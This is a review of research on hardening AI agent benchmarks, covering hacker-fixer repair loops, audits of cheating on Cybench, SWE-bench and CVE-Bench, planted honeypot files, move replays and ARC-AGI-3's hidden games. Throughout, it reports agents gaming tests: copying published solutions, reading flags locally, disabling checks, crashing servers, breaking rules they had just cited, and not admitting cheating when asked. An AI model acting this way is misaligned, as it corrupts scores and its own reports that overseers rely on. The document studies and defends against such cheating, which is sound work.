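Finding and closing exploits by hand is slow. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, from June 2026, automates the work with three models in different roles. The researchers' audit of command-line tasks had already found 323 exploitable environments, often with several unrelated exploits in the same task. One repair is rarely enough in such cases, so the method repeats a cycle:

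1. A solver, which tries to do the task honestly, gets up to four attempts at the original version. The researchers exclude the task if all four fail.
2. A hacker, which tries to pass without doing the task, gets up to three attempts. After each failure, it receives a summary of what it tried. If all three fail, the loop ends.
3. A fixer studies the successful attack and edits the scoring code or the task's environment to block it. It can also rule that the attack was really an honest solution, and three such rulings in a row end the loop.
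4. The solver attempts the edited task. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.
5. The hacker attacks the new version. The loop runs for at most ten rounds of attack.

For the first eight rounds, the hacker can read the scoring code. This lets it find weaknesses that a stronger model might otherwise find later by guessing. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs through a common pool.

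The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the scoring code. They used 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a set of tasks from KernelBench, in which a model writes a program for a graphics processor that has to give the right answer faster than a reference program.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench: before | KernelBench: after | Terminal-Bench: before | Terminal-Bench: after |
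|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench was easier to harden than Terminal-Bench because all its tasks use the same scoring code, so a repair found on one task works on the others. The final code for the task used in the evaluation contained repairs found on 13 other tasks and none found on that task itself. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so most repairs have to be developed from scratch. Bercovich and colleagues say the exploits in their collection are hard to patch for the same reason.

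A few tasks can't be fixed. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two.

The 0% on KernelBench comes from 49 attacks without hints, so the true rate could be several percent. If a fraction $p$ of such attacks would succeed, the chance of seeing none in 49 is $(1-p)^{49}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 6%. The researchers also recorded the attacks once and scored them against each version of the code, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the repairs.

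The loop's final code also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers had used a fixed reference program as the solver. That program never used the standard method for submitting custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The revised code accepted 98% of honest solutions and blocked every recorded attack.

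### Whether a weaker model's repairs hold

Designers have to harden a benchmark with current models, but it will later be used to test better ones. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested an improved loop intended to address this problem. The loop first moves the scoring code into a separate sandbox and copies over only the agent's output files. The fixer can then edit the scoring code, the task's environment or the list of files to copy. Each repair must pass three checks: a model must find that the repair doesn't change what the task requires, every stored honest solution must still pass, and a fresh solver must complete the task.

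The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks over up to 15 rounds, then attacked them with three stronger models. Only some attackers could read the scoring code. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker | Code hidden: original | Code hidden: separated | Code hidden: hardened | Code visible: original | Code visible: separated | Code visible: hardened |
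|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

The weaker model's repairs hold up fairly well against stronger attackers that cannot see the scoring code, but they still fail about half the time against attackers that can. Separation alone does little to stop attackers that can see the code, since they can read what it accepts and put that in the files they submit. This is a problem for any benchmark that publishes its scoring code.

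It also casts doubt on the earlier result for KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues hardened 53 of its tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5 then succeeded in 81.1% of attacks when it could see the code, and in none when the code was hidden. On one task, the loop blocked five different exploits and stopped because the hacker could find no more. Opus 5 found another, which ran the real work on a processor that the timer didn't measure.

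More rounds helped, but by less each time. Opus 5's success rate with the code visible fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, and from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. Letting the hacker see the code mattered a great deal. When Luna had to attack without seeing it, the final rate was 91.2%. The process cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, so designers could afford to repeat it with each new model.

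Across all three sets, Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks without seeing the code. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Those 201 tasks may still be exploitable. If each attempt had a 20% chance of succeeding, all three would fail about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

Zeng and colleagues also report that 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (53%) are exploitable, while *Terminal Wrench* reports 14 (16%) and the June study reports 13 (15%). All three papers describe 3,632 successful hacks by the same three models, so the counts probably differ because the researchers filtered and counted tasks differently, not because they found new attacks.

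### Honest solutions and old scores

Stricter checks often reject honest work. In the June study, the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench fell from 76% to 65%, even though a solver had approved each repair. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a check that compared the calculations with a reference. The check stopped faked results but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

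The three checks in the October study prevented most of this damage. Opus 5 solved tasks honestly in 93.1% of attempts before hardening and 91.2% afterwards, but in only 71.2% after hardening without the checks. Testing repairs against stored solutions alone was not enough to protect honest work. On an image-classification task, one repair accepted all 11 but failed a fresh solver, whose program needed a file that the repair no longer copied. Losses were larger on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

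Scoring code can also be too strict from the start. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents before and after these repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958). Scores from before and after the repairs are therefore not comparable, although an old ranking may still be roughly right.

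Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show how an update affects old results. A change in the first number means the tasks or the agent's environment changed, so testers have to run the agents again. A change in the second number means only the scoring code changed, so testers can score the old runs again. A change in the third number means the old scores still stand. Rescoring is possible because Terminal-Bench has saved each run's output files since version 3.0.

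Rescoring is fair to honest runs, but it can underrate an agent that cheated. A run that used a blocked exploit now scores zero, although the agent might have solved the task honestly if the exploit had failed, as o3 did when the metadata file was gone. Finding out whether it would have requires running the agent again.

### What should carry over to games

Separating the scoring code should work better for games than it did for Terminal-Bench, where agents submit programs and files that the scoring code has to run or interpret. In a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, the agent submits only moves, and the server calculates the result. If the score comes from a replay, the two most common exploits in *Terminal Wrench*, empty programs and made-up output, have no equivalent. The advantage disappears if the evaluation harness accepts a saved game or a log from the agent's machine.

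The difference between KernelBench and Terminal-Bench suggests which repairs will carry over from one game to another. Every ARC-AGI-3 game uses the same code to count actions and calculate RHAE, so one repair to that code protects all 135. But each game has its own rules and win conditions, just as each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so designers will probably have to harden the games one by one. The public games' source code is available, so the results for attackers who can see the code are the better guide for those games.

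Human players also provide legitimate solutions for testing repairs to a game's scoring code. After each repair to ARC-AGI-3, designers could replay the moves of people who finished each game. This would reveal a check that rejects ordinary play, but might miss one that rejects an unusual strategy nobody tried.

Changing a game's rules takes more work than changing its scoring code. If the designers correct only how they count actions, they can recalculate old scores from the recorded moves. But fixing a bug in the game itself may change what the same moves do, so the agents have to play again. The human baseline may need replacing too, because the people who set it played the old version. Retesting with about ten players per game is practical for a few games but slow for many.

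Scoring code that reads the exact game state can still reward the wrong behavior if the designers chose the wrong condition for winning. For example, a replay of the boat's run in CoastRunners would confirm every point it earned in the lagoon. About a quarter of the runs in *Terminal Wrench* followed the instructions literally but not as intended, and games can have similar loopholes. Automated attacks can help find them, but someone still has to decide what the game was supposed to reward.

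## Forbidding shortcuts and checking the records

Scoring code cannot reject a copied solution if every move in it is legal. Designers who cannot remove a shortcut can tell agents not to use it and check the records afterwards for violations.

### Telling agents not to cheat

The best evidence on prohibitions comes from capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the player must find a secret string (the flag) hidden in a computer system. Like games, they have a clear goal and an automatic check for winning. In July 2026, Kouremetis and three colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a public set of tasks from past hacking competitions. The models could run code and search the web, where people have posted solutions to many of these puzzles.

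Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The first did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution online or reading the flag from configuration files. The strict prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that the test was monitored and that any violation would result in automatic failure.

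The researchers audited all 1,518 transcripts. They excluded 23 from the results because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without taking any action.

| | No instruction | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Honest solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

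The pass rate counts every captured flag, while the honest solve rate leaves out runs with any sign of cheating. Without instructions, the gap between them was about 15 percentage points, but it was much larger for some models. For example, GPT-5.4 captured ten flags, only two of them without signs of cheating.

The honest solve rate may understate what a model can do, because every cheated pass counts as a failure. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 8 of them honestly. Under the standard prompt it passed 20, all honestly. GPT-5.4's honest passes rose from two to nine. Both models had evidently been looking up answers to puzzles they could solve. A prohibition is therefore useful even to an evaluator who can detect every cheated run, because it makes more agents attempt the task honestly. Other puzzles were beyond the models. On one cryptography task, ten models passed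 without instructions and three under the strict prompt, but none passed honestly in either condition.

Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strict prompt. The prompts worked better against some shortcuts than others. Web cheating fell from 161 runs to 25, but the number of runs in which an agent looked for the flag on its own machine rose from 15 to 20, although both prompts forbade this. Seven models did this only under the strict prompt. That prompt listed files the agents must not read, and some of them may have learned from the list where to look.

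In seven runs under the strict prompt, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the solution and used it to capture the flag.

It is less certain whether the prompts ever increase cheating. Kouremetis's blog post about the study reports that they did so in four models, but the paper treats the increases as noise. The largest was for Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks without instructions, 16 under the standard prompt and none under the strict one. The rise coincided with unusually long sessions and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The number of tasks passed by cheating rose from one to two for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the standard prompt, and from none to two for Qwen3 Coder Next under the strict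 one. The researchers estimate that two identical sets of 23 runs could differ by about four tasks by chance, so the paper's interpretation is better supported than the blog post's.

The strict prompt combined a more detailed rule with a warning about monitoring and a threat, so the study cannot show which of these mattered.

Shorter reminders also help. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work to a varied set of tasks. Cheating often fell substantially but did not stop, much as Roth and colleagues found in text games. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

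The task description also affects how often agents cheat. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. An agent told to beat the best algorithms could reasonably conclude that it is allowed to use a chess engine, so some of what looks like cheating may be a misunderstanding that a clearer description would prevent.

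A rule can also forbid too much. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a prompt that barred agents from looking up any additional information about a software flaw. The evaluators considered it reasonable to download the software's source code, so they rewrote the rule to allow this and forbid only published analyses and attack code. CAISI recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. For a puzzle game with unknown rules, the prompt could allow an agent to write its own simulation of the game but forbid it to open the game's files or start a second copy.

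### Reading the transcripts

A rule has little effect unless someone checks whether agents follow it. The transcripts in the Dreadnode study average about 111 messages each, so people need a long time to read them all. Evaluators often have a language model read transcripts first.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, did this with its old test logs in 2025. Language models searched the logs for cheating, and people confirmed every successful case. NIST gives the share of logs in which cheating produced a passing result:

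| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking a known software flaw) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

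In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially designed request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring code checked only whether the server had stopped.

These rates are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They also exclude failed attempts, which CAISI found to be much more common. For example, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag from clues in the task description, and none succeeded.

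Models need help to review these records well. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much and then have people remove the false alarms. It also combined verdicts from several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. Reviewers became much more reliable when they could see the intended solution, because they had been mistaking unusual but legitimate solutions for cheating. For a puzzle game, this would mean giving the reviewer the rules the player has to discover.

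Kouremetis checked the transcripts for cheating in four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first read each transcript. It did well on short ones but missed evidence in those longer than 100 messages, such as one suspicious file search at step 200. A simple program therefore scanned every transcript for suspicious commands and search terms. The model then reconsidered any case where the two disagreed, and a person settled those that were still unresolved. The program could not have worked alone, because a command that reads the flag is cheating if the agent runs it on its own machine but may be the intended solution if the agent sends it to the target server.

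Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how much model reviewers miss by comparing two models' verdicts with those of human graders on runs from several coding, research and security benchmarks. GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the cases in which an agent had gained access to the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42%. Counting a flag from either model, the two together flagged 75% of these cases, but also 20% of the runs that the human graders considered clean.

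False alarms matter because cheating is often rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs involve access to the answer. The two models together would catch about 38 of them but also flag 190 clean runs. A person would have to check 228 runs, and only one in six would be a real case.

Reviewing a sample can also show that cheating is rare. If a share $p$ of runs involves cheating and a reviewer catches a share $s$ of those cases, the chance of finding none in $n$ runs is

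$$(1 - ps)^n$$

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if the reviewer is a person who catches 80% of cases, or 120 if the reviewer is a model that catches half. By the same formula, the same person would need about 370 clean transcripts to rule out a rate of 1%.

The human grades may be wrong too. Long transcripts are hard to follow, and the graders could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them. Even a careful reviewer can't find an event that the transcript doesn't record.

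An agent's commands are better evidence of cheating than its own account. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either.

### Planting files that nobody needs

An evaluator can make some shortcuts easier to detect by planting a file that no honest player needs and recording every access to it. Roth and colleagues used such files to measure how often models hack, but the files could also alert evaluators to possible shortcuts during an ordinary test.

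Phan and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, including chess and Go. In these two games, the agent starts from a favourable position against another model, and a configuration file contains the address of a game engine. Only calling the engine counts as cheating, so an agent that merely finds the address is not penalised.

GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of its board games, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, and Grok 4.7 in 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in theirs. But DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in every run of five other kinds of task, so its board game results do not show that it is generally honest. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

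The agent scaffold can also change the result. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs on average with its developer's own scaffold, and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one. A cheating rate measured in one scaffold may therefore be very different from the rate in a benchmark run with another.

A capable model may also recognise the trap and avoid it. Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where agents wrote that they suspected a test of their honesty than in other runs. This is somewhat reassuring, but suspicion could still reduce cheating. Agents that explore more may be more likely both to become suspicious and to find something to exploit, which could hide the effect.

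In a puzzle game, designers could plant a fake recording of a win, with moves that don't work. An agent that copied the moves would gain nothing, and designers could detect the copying by comparing its moves with the recording.

### Replaying the moves

These checks don't confirm the score itself, but evaluators can do so by replaying the recorded moves in a clean copy of the game and comparing the results. Wu replayed the Kepler agent's moves from the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games on ARC Prize's server. The replays reproduced the scores of both final sets of runs, 100.00 with Claude Opus 5 and 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

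Earlier sets scored lower when replayed on the server than on Wu's machine. One dropped from 98.86 to 96.38 because the agent had clicked outside the grid in the game lf52, which the server did not accept as a valid move. The benchmark score is an average over 25 games, so a drop of 2.48 points overall means a loss of 62 points on that game. Another set fell from 100 to 94.42 because two runs each contained one such click. Wu then added a check on click coordinates.

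A mismatch therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove cheating. The developer of another agent, Retrodict, also reported only one inexact replay, again on lf52. Wu describes lf52 as prone to nondeterminism, meaning the same moves may not always have the same effect.

An exact replay shows that the moves work, but not how the agent found them. The Kepler agent that read its game's source code could have passed a replay, because its moves won. A replay may also leave out most of the exploration. Wu, for example, submitted only the final pass through each game.

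Wu scanned the logs for signs that an agent had read the game's files, searched for the game online or changed its records. All 50 final runs passed. The scan can detect only the patterns it was written to find, and only in events that the software recorded. The agents could still have read the game files, even though the files were no longer in their folders, so the result depends on the logs being complete.

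Wu also corrected an earlier claim that the system had "no network access". The logs contain no outside requests by the agent, but Kepler's own software contacted an outside server at startup to obtain an anonymous key. This was discovered only when the connection timed out and crashed a program, producing an error message that included the server's name. The request was harmless, but an audit of only the agent's activity would not have found it.

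### Checking a run in progress

Researchers at NVIDIA audited their agents during play. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with one agent on each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, find out which game they were playing, read its source code, or see other runs or earlier solutions. Several layers of sandboxing enforced these rules, and the agents saw a random alias instead of each game's name.

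An automated review scanned the run 18 times, once every 30 minutes, checking the code the agents had executed and the data their tools had returned. It found no network use or game source code, and none of the games' real identifiers appeared in 13,335 agent logs. One agent tried to search the file system for its own alias, but the sandbox blocked the command before it ran.

The review also found weaknesses that no agent had used. Some log files were readable by every user on the machine, and code written in a certain way could get past one of the filters. Even if an agent had written such code, the operating system would still have stopped it from reading the game's source. Furgale and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence than a log scan alone provides, because their sandbox blocked access to the files that the scan checked for. Neither the sandbox nor the scan would detect a model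 that recognised a game from its training data.

Wu, the NVIDIA researchers and Kai (2026) all audited their own systems. Kai, an AI assistant, ran an agent on the public games, had an automatic checker and a separate reviewer examine the wins, and reported the results in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*. People who want a good score have a reason to accept a clean audit too easily, so it helps if outsiders can repeat it. Wu published the records of the 50 final runs, including 58,098 game events, along with the programs that check them. Public logs also allow checks for shortcuts that nobody knew about at the time. CAISI notes that when SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's history, the published logs let them assess the effect on the leaderboard.

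### Why estimates range from 0.3% to 37.1%

CAISI reported a cheating rate of 0.3% on Cybench, while Dreadnode reported 37.1%. Kouremetis also cites a third audit of the benchmark, the Meerkat study, which found 3.4%.

| Review | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% | Passes achieved by cheating | All logs |
| Meerkat | 3.4% | Passes achieved with published solutions or overwritten tests | Successful runs |
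| Kouremetis | 37.1% | Passes with any sign of cheating | Successful runs without instructions |
| Kouremetis | 33.0% | Attempts, successful or not | All runs without instructions |

The denominator explains a small part of the difference. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes came from 506 runs, so as a share of all runs, as in CAISI's figure, the rate is

$$\frac{78}{506} \approx 15.4\%$$

This is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

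The definitions of cheating differ too. CAISI counted a run as cheated only if cheating had produced the solution. Kouremetis counted any search for a published solution, so a pass would count as cheated even if the search found nothing and the agent then solved the puzzle itself. The study does not report how many of the 78 passes were like this.

Dreadnode's agents also had dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages, whereas those in CAISI's logs had to write commands to fetch pages. CAISI's logs also covered many older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI found only four successful cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the most capable agents it had tested.

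Kouremetis suggests that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This cannot explain the low rate of cheating that CAISI found on Cybench, because CAISI says its prompts did not forbid looking up flags and solutions.

Even for a single model, the cheating rate depends heavily on the test. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs in AISI's security tests, which set explicit rules. In the Dreadnode study, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without instructions, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the strict one.

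## Hidden games and rules about outside help

Transcripts record what an agent did during a run, so they cannot reveal help that people gave it beforehand. Developers who have seen the test games can write what they know into the agent scaffold or train a model on the games. The agent then wins by legal moves without opening a forbidden file, so neither a sandbox nor an audit will catch the outside help.

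The public code repository *ARC SAGE* contains solver programs for all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, along with notes on the games' mechanics. An agent that starts with these already has the knowledge it is supposed to discover during the benchmark.

Training can have the same effect and is harder to detect. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents tasks like the public ones, solves them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning behind them. After training on millions of such tasks, the model would find very little new in the real test. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

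Training on public tasks doesn't necessarily break a rule. OpenAI's o3 was trained on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 75.7% on hidden tasks. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet disclosed the training when he announced the score, and still called the result an important advance (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### One scaffold, two games

The Duke University scaffold shows how unevenly this kind of preparation carries over to other games. Its developers worked from three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35.

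The foundation concludes from the first result that the model can read the grid and use the controls well enough, since it needed only the right strategy. This is convincing for TR87, which may have more in common with the three games the developers knew. The two results show that a high score on one game can be a very poor guide to the next, but two games are too few to establish how often such a scaffold works elsewhere.

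### How hidden games help

A hidden set consists of games that the designers keep secret and use only for official scoring. Because developers have never seen these games, they cannot write solvers for them or give a scaffold human solutions to replay.

ARC-AGI-3 relies on hidden tasks much more than its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public tasks for every hidden one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize treats the public games as a demonstration and never reports scores for them on its official leaderboard. Those scores go on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results and ARC Prize normally doesn't verify them. One agent listed there, Tycho, has a score of 100%.

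ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets rules to keep the hidden games secret. Companies whose models it tests must agree not to retain any data from the test. ARC Prize also disables web search. It tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that such companies are under pressure to make models that work well in general.

Outside teams can ask for a verified score if they publish their code. ARC Prize reviews the code and runs it on tasks from the semi-private set (the 55 hidden games it uses to test companies' models). It accepts the new score only if it roughly matches the score on the public tasks, which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 percentage points.

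This check would easily catch a scaffold that replays public solutions, but it is not very informative when scores are low. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference is only 5.5 points, although the public score is 1.7 times as high.

The cause of that difference is unclear because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier. The testing policy describes them as harder and states that scores on the semi-private games should be higher. If the paper is right, Sol's better score on the public games is to be expected. If the policy is right, Sol may have learned something about those games in training, since they came out before the model did. Chance could also have played a part, because ARC Prize bases each official score on a single run.

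### What hidden games cannot do

Every official test reveals the games to someone. To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's servers, and it acknowledges that some information may leak over time. It tested GPT-6 Astra at four or more levels of reasoning effort in each of two setups, which means at least eight runs. Suppose that each run carried an independent 1% risk of leaving usable information behind. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one leak would be

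$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The agreements with companies are meant to keep the real risk low, and ARC Prize also plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking gap may mean that the hidden games have become known. This check becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that scores close to 100% on both sets has almost no gap, whether or not it has seen the games before.

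Hidden games can also resemble public ones, in which case practice on the public games and on imitations of them will raise the hidden score. The foundation therefore made the hidden games deliberately different, and it uses a practical test of whether two games are too alike. Let $|P_A|$ and $|P_B|$ be the lengths of two programs that each solve one game, and $|P_{AB}|$ the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

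$$|P_{AB}| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|P_A| + |P_B|\right)$$

For example, if two games each need a 200-line solver and one 200-line program solves both, the second game adds nothing. The test compares games in pairs, so it is less useful against a developer who trains a model on thousands of imitations. A hidden game could differ from every imitation and still consist of parts that the model has practised.

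Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for bugs. Wu noticed that the public game lf52 may not always respond to the same moves in the same way, and anyone can read that game's source code to investigate. A similar fault in a hidden game could affect official scores for months before the foundation found it in its own tests. The foundation could publish its hidden games once it retires them, but people would already have used the scores by then.

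Outsiders therefore have to trust the organisation that runs the test. ARC Prize has accepted donations from five AI companies. Its policy gives sponsors no special access to the hidden games and no influence over results. A panel of outside academics reviews the policy, but not every result.

Protecting the games can change what the test measures. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. The semi-private run had to use OpenAI's no-data-retention mode, which disabled the model's tool calls. The paper lists this as one likely reason for the lower score, along with unfamiliar tasks and an unstable connection.

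### The dispute over the official setup

Hiding the games stops developers from preparing for particular ones, but it doesn't determine what help a model may have during the test. The model needs software to connect it to the game, and that software also controls what the model remembers from one move to the next. The software is partly evaluation harness and partly agent scaffold, so people disagree about whether its features count as outside help.

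ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. The Standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter setup uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

| Model (2026) | Standard or earlier official setup | Setup with the company's own features |
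|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | — |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first four scores date from the benchmark's release in March, and the next two come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

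The dispute began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

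If each cell of the 64 by 64 grid takes one character, a frame takes 4,096, and the 175,000 characters the model could look back on hold only about 42 frames. By comparison, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* reports that the human baseline for one level of the public game dc22 is 578 actions.

OpenAI's best argument is that no setup measures a model alone. Discarding a model's reasoning is also a design choice, and an odd one for a model that was trained with its reasoning intact and runs that way in OpenAI's products. The two settings contain no information about the games. ARC Prize's principles also support this argument. ARC Prize wants people and AI systems to take the test under the same conditions, and the people who set the baseline could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

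ARC Prize's best argument is that a score should reflect the model's ability, not the work of the people who prepared it for the test. Human test-takers get no strategy guide, and the foundation expects that a truly general system won't need one. Using one simple setup for every model makes comparisons fair and weaknesses easy to see. The official prompt also states that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a capable model could write down what it needs. The foundation expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to be built into models anyway, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method.

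Chollet conceded much of OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

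That condition matters because reports soon mixed scores from different setups. The Decoder's headline compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first figure comes from the public games with OpenAI's settings and the second from the official test. In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own earlier coverage did so too. In the same setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

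Astra's 99.9% run also cost less than its 62.7% run ($18,817 compared with $26,098), although both exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's policy. One advantage of the Standard setup is that it can still show a difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, now that scores in the other setup have reached the ceiling. But part of that difference may reflect how well each model copes with losing its memory rather than how well it learns a game.

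### What made the difference

OpenAI changed two settings together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) changed one component at a time. The experiment tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, with one counted run per game in each setup.

| Setup | Oldest messages | Invites the model to take notes | Returns private reasoning to the model | Average score |
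|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Standard with summaries | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| The same, without the invitation | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The gap between the first and last setups is 62.6 points. Summaries alone closed most of it:

$$\frac{63.1 - 9.2}{62.6} \approx 86\%$$

When the model was not invited to take notes, summaries closed only 43% of the gap, and returning its private reasoning closed the other 57%. Notes and retained reasoning may partly serve the same purpose, since either can preserve what the model has worked out. Lencevicius did not test a setup with both.

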